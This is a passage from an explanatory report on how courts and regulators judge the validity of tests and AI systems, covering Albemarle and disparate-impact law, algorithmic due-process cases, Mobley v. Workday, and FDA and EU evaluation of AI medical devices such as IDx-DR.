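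This is more than the silence that the Supreme Court condemned, so another claimant might find a breach harder to prove. Aileen Michel has instead proposed a class action for Indigenous women whom the service assessed with the Custody Rating Scale. In the Federal Court of Appeal's *Michel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), the government did not dispute that Indigenous women as a group get higher security ratings than other women. But the lower court had made no finding on whether the scale predicted poorly for them, and Michel's own rating was at times lower than her score suggested. According to *Canadian Lawyer*, the parties disagreed about whether using a flawed tool can breach the Charter without proof that it harmed the individual. The judges let Michel rewrite her claim and apply again for permission to bring it as a class action.

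### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American employment law also addresses the quality of a test, through its rules on discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the ban covers a practice that is neutral on its face but excludes one group more than another, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote this principle, called disparate impact, into the statute in 1991. It resembles indirect discrimination in Britain.

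A worker bringing a claim must first show that a particular practice, such as a test, causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer equally well with less discriminatory effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

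This law does not require anyone to validate a test before using it. But an employer will lose if its test produces a disparity and it has no good evidence that the test predicts performance.

The four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 guidelines, is a rough way to spot the disparity. The agencies divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally treat a result below four fifths (80%) as evidence of adverse impact. If 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. New York City's bias audits of hiring software use a similar ratio.

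The four-fifths rule does not test whether a gap in pass rates could be due to chance. If six of ten white applicants pass and four of ten Black applicants do, the ratio is 67%, below the 80% threshold, but a gap at least that large would appear about two thirds of the time if race made no difference. If 6,000 of 10,000 white applicants pass and 5,000 of 10,000 Black applicants do, the ratio is 83%, above the threshold, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The 1978 guidelines allow for both situations, but people who use the ratio as a pass mark often forget this. A test may be unlawful even if its ratio is above 80%, and an employer may lawfully use a test with a lower ratio if it can validate the test.

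### Albemarle's validation study

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) is the leading case on how to judge such evidence. Albemarle ran a paper mill in North Carolina where, until 1964, only white workers could hold the better jobs. It then let Black workers transfer to the skilled "lines of progression", the series of jobs through which workers were promoted, if they passed two general ability tests, but few passed. White workers already in those jobs could keep them without taking the tests, and some who did take the tests failed.

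Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study that its managers carried out without him. They gave the tests to 105 employees in ten job groups, and two supervisors compared each employee with the others in the group. The psychologist calculated how closely the test scores matched the supervisors' rankings. The trial judge accepted the results, but the Supreme Court did not.

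The *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* had urged this result, arguing that the tests excluded Black workers and that Albemarle had not shown that they bore a demonstrable relationship to success in the jobs. The judges measured the study against the guidelines of the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, and found four main defects. Each has a close counterpart in the evaluation of AI systems, though the comparisons below are inferences, not part of the ruling.

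The Beta test was significantly related to the rankings in only three of eight lines of progression. The Wonderlic test had two supposedly interchangeable forms, but in four job groups one form gave a significant result and the other did not. Albemarle still wanted to use the tests for all the skilled lines. The judges said the company could extend a test to jobs outside the study only if they did not differ significantly from the jobs inside it, but Albemarle had never analysed what skills any of the jobs needed.

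The judges thought the uneven results suggested that the jobs did differ, but the small size of the groups could also explain the results. The groups averaged about ten people, and in a group of ten a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Even a test with a true correlation of 0.6 in every group, which would be remarkably good, would reach significance in slightly fewer than half of such groups. Either way, Albemarle had to prove that the tests worked, and it could not do so with this study.

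The same mistake occurs when an AI developer reports one average score over many tasks and a customer takes it as evidence about its own task. A model with a high average score may still do badly on insurance claims. Results that change when someone rewords the questions resemble those from the two forms of the Wonderlic, and they suggest that the evaluation is measuring something other than the ability it is named for.

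Albemarle's managers asked supervisors which of two employees "did a better job", even when the two held different jobs. The judges objected that no one could tell what criteria the supervisors had in mind, whether they all used the same ones, or whether any of them applied a stable standard. Supervisors' opinions can be good evidence, but the employer has to define what they are judging.

Many chatbot evaluations use almost the same method, in which people see two answers and say which is better. One rater may reward accuracy and another politeness or length, so the developer can average thousands of votes into a very precise number without knowing what it measures. Using a second AI model as the judge lowers the cost of the votes but doesn't clarify what they measure. A hospital buying a system to summarise patients' notes needs a count of omitted allergies and invented diagnoses, which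 a preference score does not provide.

Most of the jobs in the study were near the top of the lines of progression, but Albemarle used the tests to choose people for jobs at the bottom. A test that identifies the best senior operators does not necessarily show who can do entry-level work. The judges would allow an employer to test for a higher job if most new workers would reach it within a reasonable time, but the trial judge had made no findings on whether they would.

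The equivalent in AI evaluation is to show that a model can solve very hard problems and infer that it will do easier work reliably. Good answers to difficult exam questions are weak evidence that a model will fill in 10,000 routine forms without omitting a line. Cut-off scores raise the same problem when they are taken from another setting. Albemarle took its pass mark on the Wonderlic test from a national norm, and Essex Police first planned to use a face-match threshold from a test of another company's software.

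Albemarle's study did not represent the people applying for jobs. It covered experienced workers, only four of whom were Black, while the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the applicants were younger, largely inexperienced and in many instances not white. The mill probably could not have produced separate results for Black workers in the senior jobs, because it had kept Black workers out of them. But under the guidelines this made the evidence provisional, and the employer would have to validate the test for minorities as soon as it could.

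This is the same fault as in *Ewert*, and it is probably the most common one in AI. A developer tests a system on the data it has, and the deployer uses it on people the data does not represent. A hiring model trained on current employees, for example, has no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. Albemarle's excuse is also familiar, since past exclusion is often why the data is missing. The judges sensibly accepted that an employer may not be able to fill the gap at once, but said it must keep treating the gap as a problem.

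In a footnote, the judges added that a study needs careful scrutiny when an interested party controls it so closely and a trial is approaching, but they did not exclude such studies. Most companies test their own AI products, so a rule against self-testing would leave courts with very little evidence. A developer can make its results more credible by committing to a method in advance and letting an outsider run the test.

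Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that Albemarle's study was inadequate but feared that applying the guidelines rigidly would make validation so expensive that employers would hire by quota instead. Small employers could rarely find enough workers in one job for a convincing study. The objection is somewhat weaker for software, because one vendor may sell the same tool to thousands of employers and could pool their results. The vendor would still have to show that the jobs were comparable.

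The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back without banning the tests, and allowed the trial judge to consider provisional use while Albemarle carried out a new validation. Provisional use is more flexible than withdrawing a tool completely, but it leaves applicants subject to an unproven test in the meantime.

### A budget formula and a teacher's score

The due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment also bars state and local governments in the United States from taking away someone's liberty or property without fair procedures. "Property" includes welfare benefits to which a person is entitled and, for many public employees, their jobs. People can use the clause to challenge a score without showing that it harms one race or sex more than another.

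In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state had built the formula from records of past spending and people's needs, and many people's budgets fell when it applied the formula. Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled in 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that using it was arbitrary and violated due process. The state had discarded most of its records because they were incomplete or implausible, and had fitted the formula to the rest, which might not represent the people in the programme.

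Idaho relied on appeals to correct budgets that were too low. The judge found the appeals inadequate too, because the state's notices did not properly explain the cuts and the people hearing appeals had no clear standards to apply. A human check such as an appeal cannot correct a bad formula's errors if neither the claimant nor the official can tell what went wrong. Idaho settled in 2017 and agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets.

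Winmill went further than the Canadian judges did under section 7 of their Charter, largely because the evidence was different. Ewert could show only that no one knew how well the tools worked, while the Idaho plaintiffs could point to specific faults in how the state had made its formula.

Houston's school district rated teachers partly with a "value-added" score, which estimates a teacher's effect by comparing pupils' test results with a statistical model's predictions. The district wanted to dismiss most of the teachers whose scores were low. SAS, the software company that calculated the scores, kept its program secret, so the teachers could not examine the calculation closely enough to find its faults.

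In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers take their claim about unfair procedure to trial. The district admitted that the teachers' scores could contain mistakes, but a teacher facing dismissal had no meaningful way to check a score, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available. Each score also depended on everyone else's. Because correcting one teacher's data could change the results for the whole district, the district would not promptly correct a score even after someone found an error in it.

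But Smith rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use. The Constitution requires only that a policy of this kind be rationally related to a legitimate aim, and a crude measure of teaching can meet that standard. The teachers could therefore have lost if the district had published the code, even if the scores were just as inaccurate.

The judge also did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body cannot give people fair procedures while using a secret algorithm, it should drop the policy, and the company can keep its code secret. The district settled later in 2017 and promised not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify the scores. The Court of Appeal took a similar view of NEC's secrecy in *Bridges*.

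A right to check one's own score does not require anyone to validate the model. A teacher who finds the wrong pupils on her list can have them removed, but she cannot tell from her own record whether the model measures good teaching. To find out, she would need results for many teachers and an independent measure of how well they taught, neither of which she could get from the code.

### The retreat from enforcement in 2025

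On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC then moved to close, by the end of September, all pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Private individuals had been unable to sue under those rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the repeal left no one to enforce them.

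Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and workers can sue. A president cannot repeal a statute or overrule *Albemarle*. When the EEOC closes a complaint, it notifies the worker of the right to sue, but the worker loses an investigator who can legally demand the employer's records and has the money to pay a statistician. This loss matters a great deal when software makes the decision, because a rejected applicant usually sees only a short email. Large companies that attract class actions still have a strong reason to validate their tools, but smaller ones may reasonably conclude that no one will check theirs.

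*Albemarle* may also have less influence in court than it once did. The judges gave great weight to the EEOC's guidelines, and American courts now defer less to agencies' views of the law. A judge today could accept a study that departs from the guidelines, although most of the defects in Albemarle's study would trouble any statistician regardless.

The rulings from Idaho and Texas rest on the Constitution, so the change in federal policy does not affect them. But they came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges, and both cases ended in settlements. They also apply only to public bodies, so a private employer that rejects someone based on a secret score has no constitutional duty to explain it.

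### Mobley v. Workday

The main test case for disparate impact in AI hiring is a private lawsuit against Workday, whose software many companies use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

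Title VII mainly regulates employers, and Workday is the developer, not the employer. But in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants for them. In May 2025, a month after Trump's order, she let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action on the age claim.

In June 2026, the case survived another attempt to end it when the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The lawsuit now includes claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports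 that the judge called this "odd", because it would apparently expose a Californian company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. State law matters more to such cases now that federal agencies have withdrawn.

No court appears to have decided whether Workday's software causes a disparity or whether anyone has validated it. If the race claim reaches the question of validation, *Albemarle* will make the defence harder, because Workday's customers hire for very different jobs. Evidence that a recommendation predicts success among accountants would not show that it does among nurses. Each employer could try to validate the tool for its own jobs, but few would have enough hires, and Workday would probably have to supply much of the data.

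The age claim, which has the largest group of claimants, is easier for Workday to defend against. Under federal age discrimination law, an employer can justify a disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and need not prove business necessity. A company might meet that standard with much weaker evidence than the Supreme Court required in *Albemarle*. A ruling for Workday on age would therefore not show that its software could pass a proper validation study.

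## Pre-market testing of AI medical devices

Unlike Workday, a company that wants to sell software for diagnosing disease in the United States usually has to first show its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. How much evidence the FDA expects depends on the risk to patients and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

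### Device classes and routes to market

Federal regulations, reproduced in Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 860*, sort medical devices into three classes by how much FDA control is needed for "reasonable assurance" that they are safe and effective. For class I devices, such as tongue depressors, general rules such as registration and record-keeping are enough. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA sets for each type of device and which may include performance testing. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, support life, matter greatly to health or may pose an unreasonable risk of injury, and either those controls would not be enough or there is too little information to know. Most AI devices are in class II.

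The developer of a class II device normally files a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the section of the statute that requires it. The developer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Kavanaugh (2013), writing for a federal appeals court in *Cytori Therapeutics, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, summarised the test. The two devices must have the same intended use. They must also use the same basic technology, or the developer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

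Because a 510(k) compares a new device with one already on the market, called the predicate, the developer often does not need a trial on patients. Developers of AI that reads scans commonly test the software on stored images that doctors have already diagnosed. The comparison between devices is only as good as the evidence for the predicate, which may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device.

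FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a device that is not substantially equivalent to any other goes into class III, even if it is not especially dangerous. The De Novo route lets the developer of a new but lower-risk device ask for class I or II instead. Under eCFR's *De Novo Classification*, the FDA has 120 days to review the request. If it agrees, it creates a new device type, with special controls if the device is in class II. Later developers can then use the first device as their predicate.

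Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the developer to show that the device itself is safe and effective, regardless of what else is on sale. The main evidence is usually one or more pivotal studies, which FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) describes as definitive studies of a device for its intended use. This is the slowest and most expensive route, and very few AI devices have taken it. The route also affects whether an injured patient can later sue.

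### The legal standard of evidence

The regulations treat a device as reasonably safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. They treat it as reasonably effective when such evidence shows that it will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. A device may make mistakes and still be lawful, and the FDA decides how many are tolerable for each use.

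"Valid scientific evidence" ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories by qualified experts. It excludes isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinions and reports with too little detail for scientific evaluation. NEC's general description of its training images in *Bridges* would probably have been excluded for lack of detail. The regulations also require the manufacturer to produce the evidence, whereas the PSED places that duty on the police force that buys the software.

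A developer must prove effectiveness mainly through well-controlled investigations, unless the FDA accepts other evidence. Each study needs a clear objective, a sound way of choosing subjects, precautions against bias and a comparison with some kind of control. It must also use a device that is "standardized in its composition or design and performance", which is awkward for software that its developer may want to change every few months. The regulation dates from 1978, and its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) was almost the same as today's.

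A De Novo request must describe the results of each study it relies on, whether positive, negative or inconclusive, along with any departures from the study's plan. It must also list published reports that count against the device and discuss any other relevant data the developer knows of. If the evidence comes mainly from one investigator at one site, the developer must justify applying it to everyone else. These rules make it harder to run several studies and submit only the best one, and the FDA can decline a request that leaves out material information.

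Congress has also limited what the FDA may demand. The U.S. Code (2010) requires the agency to tell a company in writing, within 30 days of a meeting about its plans, what type of evidence would be enough to show effectiveness. The agency must also consider the least burdensome way of getting that evidence. The rule applies to premarket approval, but the FDA follows the same principle on the other routes to market.

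Many studies of diagnostic AI have no control group, so the developer sets performance goals instead. A small study can score above a goal by luck, so the software usually passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above the goal. Suppose the goal is to find 75% of cases and the software finds 78 out of 100. The 95% interval runs from about 69% to 86%, so the software fails.

### The trial of IDx-DR

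IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It examines photographs of the back of the eye and reports whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, without needing a doctor to check the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose vision each year, and doctors can treat it best when they find it early.

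The evidence came from a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The developer, IDx, which Michael Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and withheld the results from IDx until the data were final.

Between January and July 2017, the team enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care clinics. All had diabetes, and none had been diagnosed with retinopathy. Partway through, as its plan allowed, the team began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar because it might not have found enough cases otherwise. Of the 819 people in the final analysis, 319 joined this way.

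After four hours' training, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took two pictures of each eye. A professional photographer, without knowing the software's result, then took stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina and made a scan that shows swelling. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, also without knowing the software's result. The trial used their grades as the reference standard, meaning the diagnosis it treated as correct.

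The test in the clinics was much harder than an earlier laboratory test, in which experts judged the same pictures that the software analyzed. Almost identical software found 97% of cases in the laboratory, ten percentage points more than in the clinics.

| | Correct | Adjusted rate | 95% interval | Tested against | Reported endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (people with more than mild disease) | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% | 85% |
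| Specificity (people without it) | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. The raw rates were 87.4% for sensitivity and 89.5% for specificity.

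The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. Abràmoff and colleagues tested whether the true rates were above 75% and 77.5%. The higher figures, 85% and 82.5%, were the alternative hypotheses, the accuracy levels they used to plan the trial's size. Yet the paper's abstract presents the higher figures as endpoints that the software exceeded, and the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls them performance thresholds.

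The confusion is harmless for specificity, because the whole interval is above both figures. It matters for sensitivity, because the result was above 85% but the interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. Software with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 of 198 cases, as IDx-DR did, in about one trial in five. A simple calculation from the raw counts suggests that IDx-DR needed to find 161 cases to show a sensitivity above 75%, and would have needed 179 to show one above 85%.

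### Unreadable images

Eight of the 900 participants did not complete the procedures. Of the other 892, the reading centre could not fully grade 40, and the software rejected the images of 33 as too poor. (The FDA's summary gives 40 and 33 in one place, and 35 and 38 in another.) The sensitivity and specificity figures exclude these 73 people. The software produced an answer for 819 of the 852 participants with a full grade (96.1%), though almost a quarter of participants needed drops to widen their pupils first.

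Ten of the 33 people whose images the software rejected had more than mild disease. The label's instructions are to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. If all 33 went to an eye specialist, the sensitivity would be 88%, and the raw specificity would fall from 89.5% to 86% because 23 of them would not have needed the visit. If clinics instead sent the ten with disease home as healthy, the sensitivity would be 83% (173 of 208).

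For the 40 people without a grade, Abràmoff and colleagues tested the worst case by assuming the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%. The whole interval is above 75% but below 85%.

The analysis left out 13% of Black participants and 6% of white ones. Black participants were 34 of the 73 people excluded and 231 of the 819 included. The paper reports no significant difference by race between the two groups. But in a comparison of Black participants with everyone else, chance would produce a gap this large only once or twice in 1,000 trials. A comparison chosen after seeing the data should be treated cautiously. The published table also does not separate the software's rejections from missing grades, and cloudy lenses were much more common among the people excluded. Still, a reviewer concerned about bias should have asked about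 the gap.

The trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy among the remaining participants, but it could only have detected a large effect. If about 56 of the 198 people with the disease were Black, in line with their share of participants, a difference by race in the software's sensitivity would have had to be roughly ten percentage points to be statistically significant.

### The FDA's decision

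IDx filed its De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later. The reviewers thought the risk from missed cases was low, partly because retinopathy usually develops slowly and a later screening could find it. They were less concerned about unnecessary referrals because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway.

About 73% of the people whom IDx-DR flagged had more than mild retinopathy. That share would be lower in a clinic where the condition was less common. If only 10% of patients had it, about 48% of those flagged would have it.

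The special controls are stricter than anything the judges in *Bridges* required. Developers of this type of device must test it under the conditions in which clinics will use it, report a confidence interval for every measure, and examine how results vary with the operator and the camera. They must have a good reason to treat several samples from one patient as independent. This rule would also have improved the analysis of the police volunteers' repeated passes. Developers must also provide a training programme and test its effect on users.

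IDx had run a small study of whether its software gave the same answer on repeated photographs of the same person. Three operators photographed 24 people ten times each with two cameras. The software got usable images on 235 occasions, and for 23 of the 24 people it gave the same answer every time. For the other person, one of ten answers differed.

### Updating a model after authorisation

Later versions did not need a trial of the same kind. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the FDA cleared that version through a 510(k) in June 2022, after the developer ran it on images from the original trial. The software had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing the images is an easy way to compare two versions on the same patients, but it cannot show whether clinic staff still take good pictures. A developer who keeps using the same test images may also unintentionally produce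 software that works unusually well on them.

Competitors may still run new trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's developer.

A developer normally has to file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness (*21 CFR 807 Subpart E*, reproduced by MedDeviceGuide, 2026). For an AI device, this could mean filing again whenever the developer retrains the model. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the developer can make the planned changes without filing again.

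The plan has to describe each change, explain how the developer will make and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. Suppose a company wants its retinal software to work with a second camera. Its plan might commit it to collecting images from 300 new patients with retinopathy, testing the retrained model on them, and releasing the model only if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is above 80%. If the model fails, the company must keep the old version. The company would need a new application to make the software detect glaucoma as well, because that is a different use.

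These plans settle whether each new version needs a new test, which *Bridges* left open. Corsight changed its facial recognition algorithm after the Cambridge researchers reported on it, and nobody had agreed in advance how to check the new version. A change control plan would have set the test and the pass mark beforehand. But the developer judges its own test results, and the new version may reach patients before the FDA sees those results.

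The FDA first proposed guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and finalised it in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance covers all three routes to market and sets out when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

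The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, covers what developers should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. It includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performed. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which is for lower priorities. Guidance does not bind developers, though a company that ignores it can expect more questions. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians, so that more of this software can reach the market without review.

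### Generative AI

IDx-DR can give three outputs (disease detected, not detected, or images too poor), so a tester can count how often it is right. A chatbot that discusses a patient's symptoms can answer the same question differently each time, and one answer may contain both good advice and a dangerous mistake. Sensitivity and specificity do not capture either problem. The chatbot's developer may also have built it on another company's general-purpose model, which the developer cannot inspect and which may change.

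As of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices on 18 August. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and that the FDA has not said whether its existing legal powers would cover the paper's ideas.

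The FDA suggests judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that orders treatment by itself would rank high on both scales. The FDA also suggests a competence assessment, in which developers would first test the device on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm the results with clinical evidence, as AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes. The agency asks the public 26 questions, including some about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

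The approach resembles the training of doctors, who pass exams before they practise under supervision. It is reasonable as long as the second step is a real test. IDx-DR's sensitivity fell by ten percentage points between the laboratory and the clinic, even though it did one narrow task with a fixed set of answers, and a general model can fail in more ways.

The FDA also raises the idea of a master file, in which the developer of a general-purpose model would give the agency information about the model to use when reviewing other companies' devices. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device developer would still have to show safety and effectiveness independently. A master file could help with the secrecy problem that South Wales Police had with NEC, because a regulator could see information that the model's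 developer would not show to a customer.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives 19 October as the deadline for comments on the FDA's paper. Patients, clinicians and companies had sent in advice by then. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments and describes them as competing. The FDA has not yet said which advice it will follow.

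### How much evidence authorised devices have

Few AI devices have had a trial like IDx-DR's. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the developers reported only retrospective studies, which use existing data. None of the 54 devices the paper classed as high-risk had a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the data. Only 17 summaries reported any analysis of how the device performed in different demographic groups. The median sample size was 300 among the 71 summaries that gave one.

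Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published evidence on 521 authorised devices in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024). They found none for 226 (43%). Developers or other researchers had tested 148 prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials.

Both studies count only publicly available evidence. The FDA may have received evidence that neither its summaries nor any journal describes, so the figures do not show that 226 devices were untested. A retrospective study can also be good enough. For software that only measures the volume of a heart chamber on a scan, stored scans from several hospitals may provide a fair test. But a hospital choosing a product needs to know whether the test included patients like its own. The summaries often omit this, and the hospital has little more information than the public does.

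The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by February 2026, up from 950 in August 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by IntuitionLabs.

Recalls give some idea of how AI devices perform after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

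This suggests, but does not prove, that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Devices with and without clinical studies differ in other ways, such as what they do and how many hospitals use them. Many of the devices were also new, so any recall so far had to be early. An FDA recall may mean only that the company corrected its software while customers kept using it. A device without recalls is not necessarily accurate either, because a clinic may never find out which patients its software wrongly cleared.

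### The case for lighter review

While a device is under review, patients who could benefit from it go without it. IDx-DR, for example, could help Americans with diabetes, fewer than half of whom have eye examinations as often as they should. Suppose 1,000 people have more than mild retinopathy and 500 of them never see an eye specialist. If family doctors offered IDx-DR to those 500, it would detect the disease in about 436 of them, although they would still need to go for treatment. Even with a sensitivity of 75%, it would detect 375 cases that would otherwise have been missed.

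Eye specialists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which specialists who examined patients directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, judged by the same reference standard. If a regulator rejects software because it misses one case in eight, patients may have to rely on doctors who miss more.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, makes the business version of this argument in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay access and discourage investment. It supports the FDA's two scales of risk, but does not want the agency to regulate software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. Small companies probably have the most to lose, since a trial at ten clinics costs them about as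 much as it costs a large company.

These are strong arguments for cheaper studies and for reviewing low-risk devices lightly. They are weaker arguments for skipping the clinical test, because the benefit to patients depends on numbers that only such a test can supply. Before IDx-DR's trial, the best available figure for its sensitivity was 97%, and nobody knew how often novice photographers would produce unusable pictures. The true figures were still good enough, but if software replaces a competent specialist, a ten-point drop in sensitivity might mean that it does more harm than good.

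A sensible compromise is to authorise some devices on less evidence and require the developer to monitor them closely afterwards. The FDA can make this monitoring a special control for class II devices. The public would benefit only if hospitals recorded what later happened to patients, including those in whom the software had found no problem.

### Clinical evaluation in the European Union

The EU's *Medical Device Regulation* of 2017 also sorts devices by risk, but no central agency authorises most of them. A manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment and puts the CE mark on the product. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check manufacturers' work. Notified bodies are often private companies, and the manufacturer pays their fees.

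Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most diagnostic AI therefore needs assessment by a notified body.

Every device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses clinical data on whether the device is safe and works as intended. The manufacturer must specify how much clinical evidence is necessary and justify its choice. EU guidance divides the evaluation of software into three parts. For a product like IDx-DR, the manufacturer would show that the signs the software is designed to detect indicate retinopathy, that it detects them accurately, and that its results are useful for the intended patients and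 clinics.

The evidence may come from published studies or from an equivalent device, so the manufacturer does not always need a new trial. To rely on an equivalent device, the manufacturer must have enough access to that device's data to justify the comparison, which is difficult if a competitor owns the data. An American developer can usually compare its product with a rival's using public information. European manufacturers must also keep collecting clinical data after the device goes on sale and update the evaluation. The EU's AI Act will add further duties for many AI devices.

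The European system requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so most AI products there have no equivalent of the FDA's public summary. In a 2021 paper in *European Radiology*, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found none for 64 of them. A follow-up in 2025 found some evidence for about two thirds of 173 products. That is an improvement, but buyers of the remaining products still have to rely on the manufacturer and the notified body.

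### How courts review the FDA's judgement

A developer that disagrees with the FDA can go to court, but the judges are unlikely to reweigh the science. Cytori Therapeutics made two versions of a machine that extracts stem cells from human fat, one for laboratory analysis and the other for storing the cells for possible later use. It filed 510(k)s comparing its machines with ones that extract cells from blood and bone marrow. The FDA found that Cytori's machines were not substantially equivalent to these, so Cytori needed premarket approval.

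In March 2013 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision. Kavanaugh, now on the US Supreme Court, wrote that the judges had only to decide whether the FDA's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. The FDA had concluded that processing fat is a different use from processing blood. It also had new questions about an enzyme in the storage version. The FDA had previously allowed the enzyme only for liquefying waste fat, and the enzyme might affect cells that doctors later put into patients. Kavanaugh wrote that the court was "ill-equipped to second-guess that kind of agency scientific judgment".

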